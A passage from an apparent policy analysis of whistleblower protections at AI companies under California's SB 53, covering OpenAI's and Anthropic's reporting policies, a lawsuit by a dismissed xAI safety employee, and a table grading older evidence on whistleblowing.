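A company can protect reports that the law leaves out, and OpenAI says it does. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026) covers any good-faith concern that its technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society", including gaps in red-teaming and emerging risks from new capabilities. "Good faith" means a reasonable belief. The policy has no casualty threshold and applies to contractors and interns as well as employees. Staff may go to outside authorities without telling the company, and the policy names California's Attorney General as the place to report breaches of SB 53 and potentially catastrophic safety issues. It encourages unsure staff to "tell us anyway" about possible misconduct, because early reports stop small problems from growing. As written, the policy offers almost exactly what critics of SB 53 wanted from the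 statute.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that internal policies like OpenAI's create enforceable rights only if they say so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. AIWI found that the new policy at least partly met eight of the 13 recommendations it had sent OpenAI on an earlier version. It found no commitment to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide both without saying so in the policy.

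The policy also handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. A credible report of misconduct leads to an investigation, while a safety concern leads to a review of whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The policy says this review is not a formal investigation. An engineer could therefore hear that senior managers had considered the leaky test environment and accepted it, which is unlikely to persuade her that reporting works.

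Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on catastrophic risk. Reports go through NAVEX, the hotline contractor whose records Stubben and Welch studied, to the executive in charge of those rules, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. SB 53 already protects these reports where the framework it enforces contains the same rules. The policy may go further beyond the statute in who can report, since it seems to include research partners and outside evaluators, whom SB 53 leaves out. AIWI credits Anthropic with publishing free of regulatory pressure. The act doesn't require publication, but the credit is generous because SB 53 was two weeks from taking effect.

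The other companies have published little. In January 2026, AIWI listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as not having released their policies. In November 2025, xAI had told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025)). It is therefore unknown whether these companies promise more protection than the law does.

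OpenAI's policy comes close to a test of broad protection inside a lab, because it had been in force for six months when the company's models reached Hugging Face. If broad wording were enough to prompt early warnings, someone might have used the policy to report weak test environments. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone did, because no lab publishes figures on the reports it receives or their outcomes.

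### Dismissals after warnings

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026 and denies that the dismissal was related to her child-safety warnings. She disputes the reason it gave, and no public evidence settles the matter. Sayidali and colleagues argue that everyone still at the company takes such a case as a warning because almost nobody can prove retaliation. That seems right even if OpenAI's account is true, since her former colleagues also have to guess at the reason.

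Kim's case is better documented, though only from one side. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in a California court on 9 June. Kim alleges that from December 2024 he pressed for more safety work on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and warned that it could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He says he began studying racial and political bias in the model in mid-2025 and sent the legal department a report on discrimination in August. By his account, he briefed Elon Musk on Friday 12 September, and his supervisor dismissed him the following Monday, days before he was due to present his work. He says the company's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, joined the dismissal meeting by phone and objected, and that part of the motive for the dismissal was to stop his equity vesting. xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to Reuters'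 request for comment.

Kim's lawyers couldn't use SB 53, which took effect three and a half months after his dismissal. They had to present his safety warnings as reports of violations, and they cite a federal law on sharing weapons information, California's policy on AI and discrimination, and its laws against misleading consumers. Their approach shows how broadly a lawyer can apply the violation track after the fact. xAI will presumably dispute that Kim could reasonably have had those laws in mind when he spoke up.

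SB 53 would have helped him only in part. His warnings about biological weapons match one of the act's catastrophic risks, and he had moved full-time to the safety team by July 2025, so he would probably have counted as a covered employee by then. But the act's protection for reports of danger would not have covered his findings on bias, which he was working on when xAI dismissed him. He would have had to show that his older warnings about weapons contributed to the decision, not just the recent ones about bias.

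No retaliation claim under SB 53 appears to have become public in the act's first eleven months. That could mean companies are complying, staff aren't reporting, or disputes are ending privately. Many employment contracts send disputes to arbitration, which keeps them out of public view. According to AIWI, Google tried to have claims of dismissal for reporting research misconduct thrown out, and later settled. There is also no count of how many lab employees have raised concerns without trouble, so the known dismissals can't be used to calculate a rate.

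### Grading the older findings

In the table, "strong" means the older evidence is good and there is little reason to doubt that it applies to AI labs. "Weak" means the evidence is thin, or AI differs in a way that could change the result. "Untested" means nobody has measured the effect in a comparable setting.

| Finding from the older regimes | Grade for AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People report less when it is likely to cost them more | Strong | Equity and visas raise the cost, though easy rehiring lowers it for some |
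| Many stay silent because they expect nothing to happen | Strong | AIWI's survey agrees, and the state has little power over lawful dangers |
| People doubt that a problem is serious enough to report | Strong | AI risks are harder to judge than waste |
| Most people tell their own company first | Strong | Kim did, and so did most of the whistleblowers in AIWI's case studies |
| Employees rarely win retaliation claims | Weak | SB 53 claims go to court, not to OSHA, and none has been decided |
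| Claims fail because the report is out of scope | Weak | True of a fifth or more of early Sarbanes-Oxley losses, but no court has applied SB 53's threshold |
| Rewards bring in good information | Weak | They need a violation and a large penalty |
| More internal reports go with fewer lawsuits and fines | Weak | The link may reflect good management, and most of the reports concerned personnel matters |
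| Easier protection brings more false reports | Untested | Participants in the experiments knew for certain what had happened |
| A wider scope brings in more early warnings | Untested | No study has measured it under any law |

Rewards get a low grade even though the evidence on the False Claims Act is some of the best in the field. All of that evidence concerns payments that are a share of a penalty. Warnings about lawful dangers would need a different kind of payment, because there would be no penalty to share, and the evidence is little guide to how staff would respond to it.
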